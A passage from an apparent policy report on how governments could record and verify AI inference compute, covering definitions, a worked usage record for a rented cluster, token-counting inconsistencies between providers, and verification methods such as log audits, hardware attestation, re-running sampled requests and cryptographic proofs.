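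The benefit of extra inference also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. He calculated these gains from only two settings per model, but they fit his view that extra inference helps small models least on the hardest problems, where a regulator would worry most.

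Some of the debate is about what counts as inference scaling. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so its benefits come with a higher cost per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that models may use more tokens because they take on longer jobs. If a model spends $1 on a job that a person would do for $100, and $10 on a job that a person would do for $1,000, the second job takes ten times as much computing, but both cost 1% of the human price. A regulator who saw tokens per request rise tenfold could not tell from that number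 whether the model was using more tokens on the same jobs or doing bigger ones.

Records of inference volume would not close this gap either. Increasing a 500-token answer 10,000-fold produces five million tokens, which the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier could generate on one H100 in about four hours at 5 per cent utilisation. Ord notes that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need high performance on only a few questions, and these would not be noticeable in any company's monthly total.

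Testing models with ample inference compute before release is a better response. According to Ord, the code of practice for the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to consider inference compute when they assess risk. He also considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to reason at length, but thinks it would make a clear rule less clear. Using more inference compute is only one of several ways to get around a training threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two others: training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Ansari reasonably concludes that training thresholds are a useful first screen for capable models but do not govern what happens to them afterwards.

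### Work that is both training and inference

Regulators could not measure inference just by adding the word to a form. In July 2025, the White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defined the projects it covers as those with more than 100 megawatts of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". The order is meant to speed up building permits, so a single total for all four is enough. A regulator who wanted to measure inference separately would have to decide which kinds of work count as inference.

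Consider a developer that divides a month on its cluster as follows. The shares are invented, but every item is something large developers do.

| Use of the chips | Share of chip-hours | Inference share if this and all rows above count |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30% | 30% |
| Running coding agents for its own staff | 15% | 45% |
| Testing unreleased models | 5% | 50% |
| Writing synthetic training text | 10% | 60% |
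| Writing answers for reinforcement learning | 30% | 90% |
| Adjusting parameters | 10% | not inference |

Depending on how it defines inference, the developer could truthfully report that inference took 30 per cent of the month or 90 per cent. The share also depends on whether it counts chip-hours or operations. If the chips run at 40 per cent utilisation when they adjust parameters and at 10 per cent for everything else, inference under the broadest definition accounts for 90 per cent of chip-hours but 69 per cent of operations.

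Reinforcement learning causes the largest discrepancy. In the earlier example for the BIS definition of training, generating text took about three-quarters of the operations. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, and puts the reinforcement learning at about 10²⁶ operations. If three-quarters of that went to generating text, Grok 4's training total includes some 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations of inference. That is enough for a 100-billion-parameter model to write more than 700 billion 500-token answers.

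Inference during training can also replace inference later. After 40 days of learning from its own searches, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 when it searched ahead, far above the best human players, and 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional. The network had learned to do much of what once took thousands of computations per move. Ord said in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly done this with a language model. Ruiloba Portilla thinks conditions now allow it because good reasoning text has become so cheap to produce, but he could not observe whether developers are doing it. A developer that succeeded would use a great deal of inference before release and perhaps less afterwards, so a record of customer use alone would show little of the inference that made the model capable.

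European law counts such inference towards a model's training compute, but Ord notes that oversight applies only once the developer puts the model on the EU market. The training total is useful for deciding which models need supervision but not for measuring inference, because the developer does not have to show how much of it came from running a model.

Synthetic data also makes it unclear which model's training total should include the computing used to generate it. If a 100-billion-parameter model generates ten trillion tokens of training text, it uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold. The developer may train three new models on that text or sell it to another company. Adding the full amount to each new model's training total would make sense for a threshold, because each model benefits from all of the text. But a regulator who then added up the three totals would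 count the same computing three times.

Tests of unreleased models usually take much less compute. At 5 per cent utilisation, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about an hour and a quarter on one H100 to generate the 1.6 million tokens in the GPQA comparison. Tests in which agents work for hours and repeat each task many times can take thousands of times as much compute. Neither kind of test serves customers or changes the model's parameters, so a developer that divided its compute between "training" and "customers" would have no category for these tests.

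Internal agents are the hardest case to classify by purpose. They are the easiest to classify by what the chips do, because an agent that writes code for the developer's own researchers uses the same kind of computing as one that works for a paying customer. Companies may still record the internal agent's computing as research, as Anthropic does in its accounts. The agent may also start a training experiment, wait for the results and write the next version, so that training and inference alternate on the same cluster all day. Its work may become training data after the company has filed its report for the month. Outsiders would have even more trouble telling these activities apart than the company's own accountants.

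## What a record of inference use would have to contain

A record of inference use has to connect the hardware a company had with the work its models did on it. When a developer rents its chips, neither the developer nor the cloud company could fill in the whole record alone, because the cloud company has the hardware data in its billing system and the developer has the data on its models in the software that serves them.

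### Computation available and computation performed

Heim and colleagues call the hardware side of this task "compute accounting," which means estimating how much computation a customer used on a particular cluster. They describe one theoretical method and one empirical method.

The theoretical method multiplies the peak rate of the chips allocated to a customer by the length of the rental and an assumed utilisation. Without the utilisation figure, the result is the most the customer could have computed. The data come from billing records, which Heim and colleagues consider very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify.

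The empirical method uses measurements taken while the chips run. Counters inside a chip can show how many instructions it executes, and providers can also measure memory traffic, traffic between machines and power. Only some providers collect data on individual machines, and some counters require the chip maker's own tools. Power is a rough guide to the amount of arithmetic because the two do not rise in proportion.

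The choice of counter matters for inference because one common counter measures only the share of time a chip was running any program. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory can score close to 100 per cent while doing a tenth of the arithmetic it could do.

A developer can also estimate computation by multiplying the number of tokens processed by twice the number of active parameters. A cloud company usually can't do this for a customer because it avoids inspecting customers' code and data. A government that had both the hardware estimate and the token estimate could compare the computation that was available with the computation that the reported work required.

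### The fields

The table lists the fields a record of inference use would need. "Operator" means the company that runs the serving software, whether it owns or rents its chips.

| Field | Question it answers | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and customer | Who ran the model, and for whom? | operator |
| Model and version | Which model did the work? | operator |
| Place | In which country and data centre? | hardware owner |
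| Chip type and chip-hours | How much hardware was set aside, and for how long? | hardware owner |
| Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens | How much did the model read and write? | operator |
| Average and peak concurrent sessions | How much was running at once? | operator |
| Internal or external use | Did the model work for customers or for the company itself? | operator |
| Agents or single requests | Did the model work through long tasks on its own? | operator, in part |

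The record would need to name each customer's ultimate parent company, which BIS already requires in its shipment reports for chips. OpenAI treats each sub-organisation separately in its usage reports, so without the parent's name, a corporation with ten of them could look like ten medium-sized customers. The record would not need to name individual users, and an operator could combine its small customers into one line.

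The model field needs a more precise identifier than a commercial name, because a developer can replace a model without changing its name. A cryptographic hash is more reliable. It is a short code that software calculates from the parameter file, and it changes if any parameter does. For a modified model, the record should also name the model it was made from. Otherwise, a thousand customised copies of one model would appear to be a thousand unrelated models.

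The place recorded should be the building that houses the chips. Operators often record a less exact location. Ansari found that the location data offered by large providers show the region that received or routed a request, but not which hardware processed it. If operators used the site codes that data centres use in their energy filings, officials could link a model to a site's electricity use, which they cannot do now.

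The average and peak number of sessions both matter because a quarterly average hides short bursts. The simplest definition of a session is a request the model is currently processing. Under this definition, a coding agent doesn't count while it waits 20 minutes for a test to finish, and an agent that starts five helpers counts as up to six sessions. Counting open conversations instead would give much higher numbers, since most open chat windows are idle.

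The field for internal use closes a gap in rules that apply only to sales. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to avoid oversight by classifying its computing as internal. For a developer, this field should have separate lines for agents used by staff, tests, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Officials could then add up the lines that fit their definition of inference, and companies would not have to choose a definition for them.

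The last field is the least reliable. A developer knows when someone uses its own agent product, but a customer can build an agent whose individual requests look like questions from a person. Operators would therefore need the option "unknown" in addition to "person" and "agent".

### What providers already meter

Providers already count most of the tokens, because they charge for them. OpenAI's *Usage*, the reference page for its reporting system, lists input, cached and output tokens, which a customer can break down by model, project and user. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes similar counts for periods as short as one minute, usually available within five minutes of a request. Ansari finds that Google and Amazon also report tokens for each request, and rates this kind of metering as ready to use.

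| Field | OpenAI's usage totals | Anthropic's usage totals |
|---|---|---|
| Model | yes | yes |
| Input, cached and output tokens | yes | yes |
| Reasoning tokens | only in each response | only in each response |
| Place | no | "US", "global" or not available |
| Agents | partial label | separate report for Claude Code |
| Concurrent sessions | no | no |
| Chip type and chip-hours | no | no |

The fields at the bottom are missing because they do not determine what customers pay. Operators still have much of this information, because their software has to track how many requests it is processing in order to schedule the next one, and payments for the chips leave records.

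OpenAI's November 2026 reference lists a label for activity from its Agents API, a service for building agents. OpenAI did not list this label in July. The label separates this activity from "unlabeled" activity, but OpenAI warns that the latter includes activity of unknown origin, so a regulator could not treat it as single requests. Anthropic's *Usage Report* has a separate daily report on users of Claude Code, its coding agent.

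Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers cannot see this text but pay for it as output. In the company's example, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the visible answer is 14 per cent of the output. A record based on visible text would miss most of the output in this example, and one that added reasoning tokens to output tokens would count the reasoning twice, because the output total already includes it.

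A reporting form would have to define each of these terms, because companies use the same words differently. OpenAI's total for input tokens includes tokens read from the cache and tokens newly written to it. Anthropic reports these separately. A sample record in Anthropic's documentation has 1,500 uncached input tokens, 1,500 newly written to the cache and 200 read from the cache. OpenAI's method would count all 3,200 as input tokens.

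Even the label "uncached" can mislead, because both companies exclude tokens newly written to the cache, which the model must process once before storing the result. In Anthropic's sample, the model processed 3,000 input tokens, twice the number in the uncached field. The worked record below uses "uncached" for every token the model processed, including those it then stored.

Forum posts by software developers describe other inconsistencies. *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer* shows a Google response with 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 are presumably reasoning tokens, which Google lists separately when customers use the same model through a different Google service. Adding only the input and output counts would miss about four-fifths of the tokens. Google may have corrected this since, but a regulator would need to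 test what each company's token counts include before comparing them.

These usage reports also cover only part of what a developer runs. They are made for customers who buy access through an API, so they leave out the developer's own chatbot and its internal work. Anthropic's automated reports also leave out Claude Platform on AWS, its service on Amazon's cloud, whose customers must check their usage on a web page. A developer would have to combine data from several systems to produce one complete record.

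### One quarter on 20,000 chips

The following record is invented, but its quantities are realistic. A developer rents 20,000 H100-class chips for 90 days and uses them to run one model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | one developer, on chips rented from one cloud company |
| Model | one version, 100 billion active parameters, 16-bit arithmetic |
| Place | one data centre in Virginia |
| Hardware | 43.2 million chip-hours |
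| Uncached input tokens | 60 trillion |
| Output tokens | 20 trillion, of which 14 trillion are reasoning |
| Cached input tokens | 140 trillion |
| Concurrent sessions | 51,000 on average, 120,000 at the peak |
| Use, by output tokens | 85% external, 15% internal |
| Type, by output tokens | 60% agents, 25% single requests, 15% unknown |

The chip-hours come from the rental, and the available computation follows from a rounded peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip:

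20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours

43.2 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations available

The model processed 80 trillion uncached tokens, counting input and output together. At two operations per active parameter, they required:

2 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹³ = 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The implied utilisation is therefore about 10 per cent, which is normal for inference. The session figures are also consistent with the token figures. Twenty trillion output tokens in 90 days is 2.6 million a second, or about 51,000 streams at 50 tokens a second. If the peak of 120,000 lasted an hour, it raised the quarterly average by about 32 sessions, too little to detect from the average alone.

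A government would learn far more from this record than from a cluster report. Officials would know which model the chips ran, that agents accounted for most of its output, and that about 7,700 of the average 51,000 sessions were used for the developer's own work.

They could not be sure that the record was complete. If the chips could have reached 20 per cent utilisation, they could have performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Subtracting the reported work leaves 1.5 × 10²⁵, enough for another 76 trillion tokens. The same chips could therefore have run an unreported workload about as large as the reported one without making any figure in the record false.

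The size of this gap depends heavily on the assumed peak rate. Heim and colleagues give an example in which 60,000 H100s take 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 34 per cent utilisation. This implies a peak rate of only 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, well below the H100's published 16-bit peak. At that lower rate, the reported work would represent 16 per cent utilisation, and a limit of 20 per cent would leave room for an unreported workload less than a quarter as large as the reported one. The form should therefore specify a peak rate for each type of chip.

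An extra field for active chip-hours would help more. If the chips ran a program for only 21.6 million of their 43.2 million hours, the reported work would imply about 20 per cent utilisation during those hours, leaving no room for another sizeable workload under the 20 per cent limit. If the chips were active all the time at 10 per cent utilisation, officials would have reason to ask why, since the cause could be an unreported workload or just inefficient software.

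### Counting the same work twice

If the cloud company and the developer both reported the 20,000 chips, a national total would include 86.4 million chip-hours instead of 43.2 million. Discarding one report would lose information, since the cloud company knows the hardware and the developer knows the token count. It would be better for each report to name the other party and give a shared contract number. Officials could then match the two reports, taking chip-hours from the hardware owner and the token count from the operator.

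Tokens can also be counted twice when companies resell them, so only the company that runs the model would report them. A travel website that bought five trillion tokens from the developer and sold the answers to its own users would name the developer as its supplier but report no tokens. A cloud company that runs another developer's model for its own customers would report those tokens as the operator. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI thought was missing from its estimate for OpenAI, would then appear under Microsoft and still count towards the totals for those models.

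This rule matters most for openly published models. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, although they add that their proposals could help if a government wanted to regulate such services. A rule on inference would have to cover these services, since only the company that hosts an open model and sells its answers can count the tokens.

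A host may rent its chips from a cloud company, which rents them from a data-centre owner. The host is the operator if it sells answers, but if it rents out whole servers and the tenant installs a model, the tenant is the operator and the host can report only chip-hours. A regulator would add up the tokens for one open model across all operators, using the hash or the name of the original model. The total would still leave out copies on people's own computers and on the servers of companies too small to report.

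Data quality also varies among hosts of the same model. *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics* describes OpenAI's open model running on Groq's service, which returned reasoning text but always reported zero reasoning tokens. *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?* describes the same problem with Google's hosting in November 2025. Google's total still appeared to include the reasoning tokens, so only the breakdown was wrong. A regulator who used that field to compare how much different models reason would get wrong results.

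### Why equal token counts can mean unequal work

Processing a token takes more computing with a large model than with a small one. If the developer in the example had processed 72 trillion of its 80 trillion tokens with a model of 5 billion active parameters, and the other 8 trillion with the 100-billion-parameter model, it would have used 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.6 × 10²⁵. The large model would have processed 10 per cent of the tokens but accounted for 69 per cent of the computing. A company's total token count is therefore of little use unless it is broken down by model.

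The number of tokens in a text also depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens in 1,012 parallel sentences in 18 languages, using 16 tokenisers. For English, the highest count was 1.22 times the lowest. For Tamil and Khmer, it was more than five times the lowest. A company could replace its tokeniser and report far fewer tokens for the same conversations in Tamil. The model would do less work, but an official could mistake the change for a fall in use.

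The example assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but an H100's peak rate doubles at 8 bits, so the same tokens would imply only 5 per cent utilisation. A limit of 20 per cent would then leave room for an unreported workload almost three times as large as the reported one. Multiplying operations by bit length, as TPP does for chips, would give one measure for both precisions. Operators would have to state the precision of the arithmetic on the form, because some store parameters at 4 bits to save memory and convert them to 16 bits before calculating.

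When many requests begin with the same long document, the operator can process it once and keep the result in memory. Counting the 140 trillion cached tokens in the example as new work would overstate the operations, raising the total to 4.4 × 10²⁵ and the implied utilisation to 28 per cent. Leaving them out altogether would understate chip time, because the model has to read the stored result for every token it writes. For a small model writing 420-token answers, Aun and colleagues calculated that a cached input token takes 64 per cent as much chip time as a new one, and measured 58 per cent. The record should therefore list cached tokens on their own line, outside the total for operations.

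Some of the computation in inference produces no billable tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, discarding the ones it would not have generated. If the large model checks five tokens for every three it keeps, it performs about two-thirds more operations than if it processed only the tokens it kept. An honest company's hardware measurements could therefore be higher than an estimate based on its token count. Ansari considered separate accounting for draft models as an oversight tool but left it out, having found no provider that offered it.

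The number of requests that a chip handles together has the largest effect on its efficiency, because they share the cost of reading the parameters. Aun and colleagues express the data the chip must move per token as:

data per token = W ÷ n + K

Processing conversations together reduces the data a chip must move for each token, because the conversations share one read of the model's parameters. For a model with 8 gigabytes of parameters and 0.27 gigabytes of stored data per conversation, the chip moves 8.27 gigabytes per token when it handles one conversation. When it handles 32 together, it moves 0.52 gigabytes per token, about a sixteenth as much. For a similar case on one workstation chip, Aun and colleagues calculated that the cost of an output token falls 22.5-fold as the number of conversations rises from 1 to 70.

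No meter for individual requests can have all three of these desirable properties: its readings add up, they don't depend on other customers' traffic, and they exactly match the hardware used. The proof compares serving the same 32 requests together and one at a time. If the readings add up and don't depend on other traffic, the total is the same in both cases. But the hardware does about sixteen times as much work when it serves the requests one at a time, so the total cannot match the hardware used in both cases.

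The number of conversations sharing a chip affects the chip time and energy used per token, but not the arithmetic. A government can therefore add up operations without knowing how busy the chips were, but it needs that information to convert operations into chip-hours. Average requests per batch would be a useful extra field, especially for judging whether an implied utilisation of 10 per cent is reasonable.

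### Which unit answers which question

| Question | Best unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much hardware did inference occupy? | chip-hours, by chip type | includes idle time |
| How much computation did it require? | operations, with bit length | requires the model's active parameters |
| Is the use of one model growing? | tokens, by type | not comparable between models |
| How much is running at once? | concurrent sessions, with tokens per second | depends on the definition of a session |
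| Could there be unreported work? | chip-hours and operations together | depends on the assumed utilisation |

Tokens are the easiest unit to collect, but they are also the easiest to misread because the computing needed for each token depends on the model. According to Aun and colleagues, China's National Data Administration reported more than 140 trillion token calls a day by March 2026. That would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day if the average model had 5 billion active parameters, and ten times as many if it had 50 billion. The figure is good evidence of growth, since the same agency reported about 100 billion a day in early 2024, but it doesn't show much about how much computing China uses for inference.

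The number of sessions comes closest to the number of copies at work, which Ord wanted governments to know. The record should also give the sessions' speed, since a higher number can mean that each one runs more slowly. Operations are better than tokens or sessions for comparing whole companies.

Some sellers, including Google and Microsoft, already convert tokens into units that account for differences between models, but Aun and colleagues note that each unit applies only to its own seller and has no published derivation. They propose a common one, the Reference Inference Unit, equal to the work of generating one token with a particular 8-billion-parameter model under fixed conditions. In their simulation, billing by raw token count made one customer pay 7.4 times as much as another for the same chip time. The new unit reduced this ratio to 2.4, and correcting for how many requests ran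 together reduced it to 1.06. The simulation was based on measurements of three workstation chips and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest services.

A government could collect the underlying counts and convert them itself instead of choosing one of these units for the form. Aun and colleagues show why this is safer. Their unit is a weighted sum of counts, so anyone who has kept the counts can recalculate old totals exactly when the weights change. If a company had reported only "1.6 × 10²⁵ operations", officials could not correct the figure after discovering that its formula had left out long contexts.

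For long contexts, the record also needs the square of each request's input length, because the work of comparing tokens with one another grows with the square of the length. Two requests of 100,000 tokens have the same total length as one of 1,000 and one of 199,000, but the unequal pair requires almost twice as much of this work. Aun and colleagues therefore keep both the length and its square. An operator could report quarterly totals of both to the government without disclosing any individual request.

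The remaining difficulty is that many developers keep the number of active parameters secret. They could instead report the operations needed for a standard task of 100,000 tokens, as the EU's voluntary form already suggests, and officials could scale that figure to the total number of tokens to get the total operations. But this would not really protect the secret, because dividing the operations by twice the number of tokens gives roughly the number of active parameters.

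## How reported inference use could be checked

The 20,000 rented chips in the sample record could have run an unreported workload about as large as the reported one. Officials could look for such a workload by comparing the company's figures with bills and electricity meter readings, or by auditing its logs. More intrusive checks include collecting signed statements generated by the chips, rerunning a sample of the company's work and requiring mathematical proofs. These technical checks mostly establish which model produced an answer, so officials would have to rely mainly on accounting to tell whether the reported total is complete.

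### Comparing tokens with bills and electricity

The least intrusive check compares figures from different companies. The developer reports tokens, the cloud company's invoice shows chip-hours, and the electricity supplier's meter shows energy.

Electricity readings are most useful for finding undeclared hardware. At Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, the 20,000 chips could use at most 55 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. If a site that declared only these chips used 80 gigawatt-hours for computing, its owner would have to explain what else was running. A reading of 39 gigawatt-hours, or 70 per cent of the maximum, would not suggest undeclared hardware, but it could fit either the reported workload or one twice as large.

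Officials could check reported token counts against customers' invoices. In the example, 85 per cent of the 20 trillion output tokens went to outside users. If all of those users paid, invoices should account for 17 trillion tokens. The other three trillion were for internal use, so officials could check them only against the developer's own logs.

The comparison is weaker when one company supplies the information on both sides. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with data centre operators. If a company runs its own data centres, its electricity supplier may be the only outside source.

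Heim and colleagues also think providers could use billing and basic hardware data to tell training from inference, though they list evasion as an unsolved problem. Such a test could support a company's declared split between the two, but confirming finer details, such as which data a customer used, would require access to the customer's code and data.

### Auditing the logs

An auditor can pick requests from the developer's log and trace each one to an account, an invoice and a machine. If 1 per cent of entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong entry.

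Sampling a log can't reveal requests that were left out of it. An auditor could test for omissions by sending requests from ordinary customer accounts and checking that they appear in the log. If the log omitted 5 per cent of requests at random, 100 test requests would have a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing this. This method doesn't cover internal use, because outsiders can't send requests to a model that only the company's staff can use.

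Companies also delete their logs after a set period. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for some designated models. An auditor who arrived at the end of a quarter would find that OpenAI had deleted the logs from the first two months. OpenAI has agreements with some customers not to retain their content at all.

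A reporting rule could require companies to keep the time, account, model and token counts of each request, but not its text. Those records would be enough to audit volume and would reduce the privacy problem. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. However, an auditor would need the text to rerun a request.

### Statements signed by the chip

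In hardware attestation, a protected part of a processor signs a statement of what software the processor loaded. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so someone elsewhere can verify it without trusting the data centre. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines a statement from an Intel processor with one from an Nvidia AI chip. The AI chip releases its encryption keys only after both statements pass verification. The hardware also encrypts the data, so the data centre's operator cannot read or alter the work.

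If the statement covered a hash of the parameter file, officials could confirm which model a machine had loaded, but not how many tokens the model had processed. To verify the token count, the attested software would need a counter that officials had inspected, and the machine would have to sign the counter's totals. Even then, the totals would cover only the machines that took part, so officials would still need a list of all the others.

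Estimates of how much encryption slows inference vary widely. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent of inference throughput on Nvidia's B200 with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. They trace much of the difference to commands sent to the chip, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In a test that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, encryption made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands, encryption made the step take only 4 per cent longer.

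Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on a single H100. Throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second (15 per cent) for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 994 to 820 (17 per cent) for a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper gives these drops as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the lower figure. The tests may disagree partly because they loaded the chips differently. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches and shrinks as they grow. For the 20,000 chips in the example, the lost output could equal that of anywhere from 200 to about 3,500 chips.

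Neither benchmark tested whether the protection can be broken. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia disables detailed profiling of the chip in this mode to prevent leaks, so officials using attestation would probably lose some of the hardware counters that could measure computation directly. Energy use hardly changes, so the comparison with electricity meters would still work.

### Running a sample again

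A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can test whether it would have produced a given answer to a given request. Rerunning the request rarely reproduces the answer exactly, because small differences in the order of calculations change the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, under settings that should have removed all randomness, and produced 80 different answers.

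Their method works around this noise. Software normally chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider shares the seed, the verifier can calculate which token the model should have chosen at each point and how far the provider's token was from being the first choice. With an honest provider, more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million output tokens for each configuration. They set the test to flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches. At that setting, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a copy compressed to 4 bits, with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Smaller changes, such as storing the working memory at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When honest results came from different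 types of chip, the basic test could not reliably detect a slight change in how randomly the 30-billion-parameter model chose its words. This matters little for compute reporting, because such a change doesn't affect the amount of computing.

A regulator would need little compute for these checks. Testing one request in a million from the example quarter would mean processing about 220 million tokens, including cached ones, because the verifier has no stored results to reuse. At 10 per cent utilisation, this would take about 120 chip-hours, compared with 43.2 million in the rental. The sample would contain about 67,000 batches of 300 output tokens. Even if the company were honest, up to 670 of these could be false alarms, so officials should combine results from many batches before accusing anyone.

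Providers could also save compressed records of the model's internal values. With these records, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens and without the seed. But the records show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote the text.

Such tests are needed. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's openly published model, gave answers that did not statistically match those from the original parameters. A mismatch could result from compression, software errors or deliberate substitution. Whatever the cause, a record that used the original model's figures could misstate the computing involved.

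Closed models are harder to test because the verifier needs the parameters. A developer could let officials run the test on its premises or inside attested hardware. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret verification material and examines only the reasoning summaries that users see. The developer would not have to hand over the parameters, but the auditor would only identify the model and would not rerun the computation.

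Re-running requests is also better at finding tokens that a company invented than tokens it left out. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing framework, treats over-reported tokens as a special case of using the wrong model, which a test of the outputs can detect. Its experiments included replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one. Customers worry about paying for tokens that the model never produced, but a government would worry more about work missing from the record. If a company doesn't disclose a request, the government has no output to test.

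### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of parameters. It then converts the model's calculation into a long list of equations and proves that every step satisfies them. A verifier can check the proof without repeating the calculation or trusting a chip maker.

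Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the overheads that developers of proof systems report. The figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 | one A100 |
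| DeepProve | 124 million parameters | 0.34–0.47 | ordinary processors |
| DeepProve | 270 million parameters | 0.69–0.94 | ordinary processors |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | about 0.30 | ordinary processors |
| Attestable | 31 billion parameters | 0.019 | one H100 |

Published estimates of zkLLM's proving time per token differ by a factor of about 2,000. The system takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues divide this by the 2,048 tokens in the pass, which gives about 0.4 seconds per token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a new proof for every token the model writes. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once, so the lower figure is a better guide to what is now possible.

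Even at 0.39 seconds per token, proving all 220 trillion tokens in the example would take about 24 billion A100-hours, more than 550 times the hours the developer rented. The example's model is also much larger than zkLLM's. Proving one request in a million would take about 24,000 hours, which a large company could afford.

If Attestable's figure is correct, proofs for the 20 trillion output tokens alone would take about 105 million H100-hours, roughly two and a half times the rental. The figure comes from a company blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

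*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster method as a compromise. On a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The paper's method took about 6 milliseconds to commit to the calculation and 12 milliseconds to verify it. However, it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones, and its proof is several megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. Both methods can verify only the answers for which the provider makes a proof.

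### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is the broadest assessment of how ready such tools are. It covers twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying claims about it and restricting it. Each receives one of four ratings:

- currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product
- near-term: the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion
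- requires R&D: key parts are missing, and development would take five to ten years
- speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea

The evidence is documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, mostly as it stood in May 2026. The vendor column below does not count Amazon, because Ansari studied it in less detail. The last column gives the rating against an operator with a state's resources.

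| Mechanism | Readiness | Vendors | State-level operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | | |
| Token counts per request | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| Classifying work by which parts of a model are active | near-term | 0 | inadequate |
| Cache and reasoning-token counts | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| Region that served a request | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| Account identity and request tracing | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
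| Energy and cost per request | speculative | 0 | inadequate |
| **Verification** | | | |
| Attestation of inference | near-term | 1 | partial |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | requires R&D | 0 | inadequate |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | requires R&D | 0 | inadequate |
| Signed tool calls and agent records | deployable | 2 | partial |
| Reports of capability tests | deployable | 2 | inadequate |
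| Records of retrieved sources | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| Readable reasoning | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| **Enforcement** | | | |
| Licensing and access control | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| Output filters | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| Limits on where inference runs | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| Rate limits | deployable | 3 | partial |
| Permissions for agents' actions | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
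| Isolated environments for tools | deployable | 3 | inadequate |
| Suspension and shutdown | deployable | 2 | inadequate |

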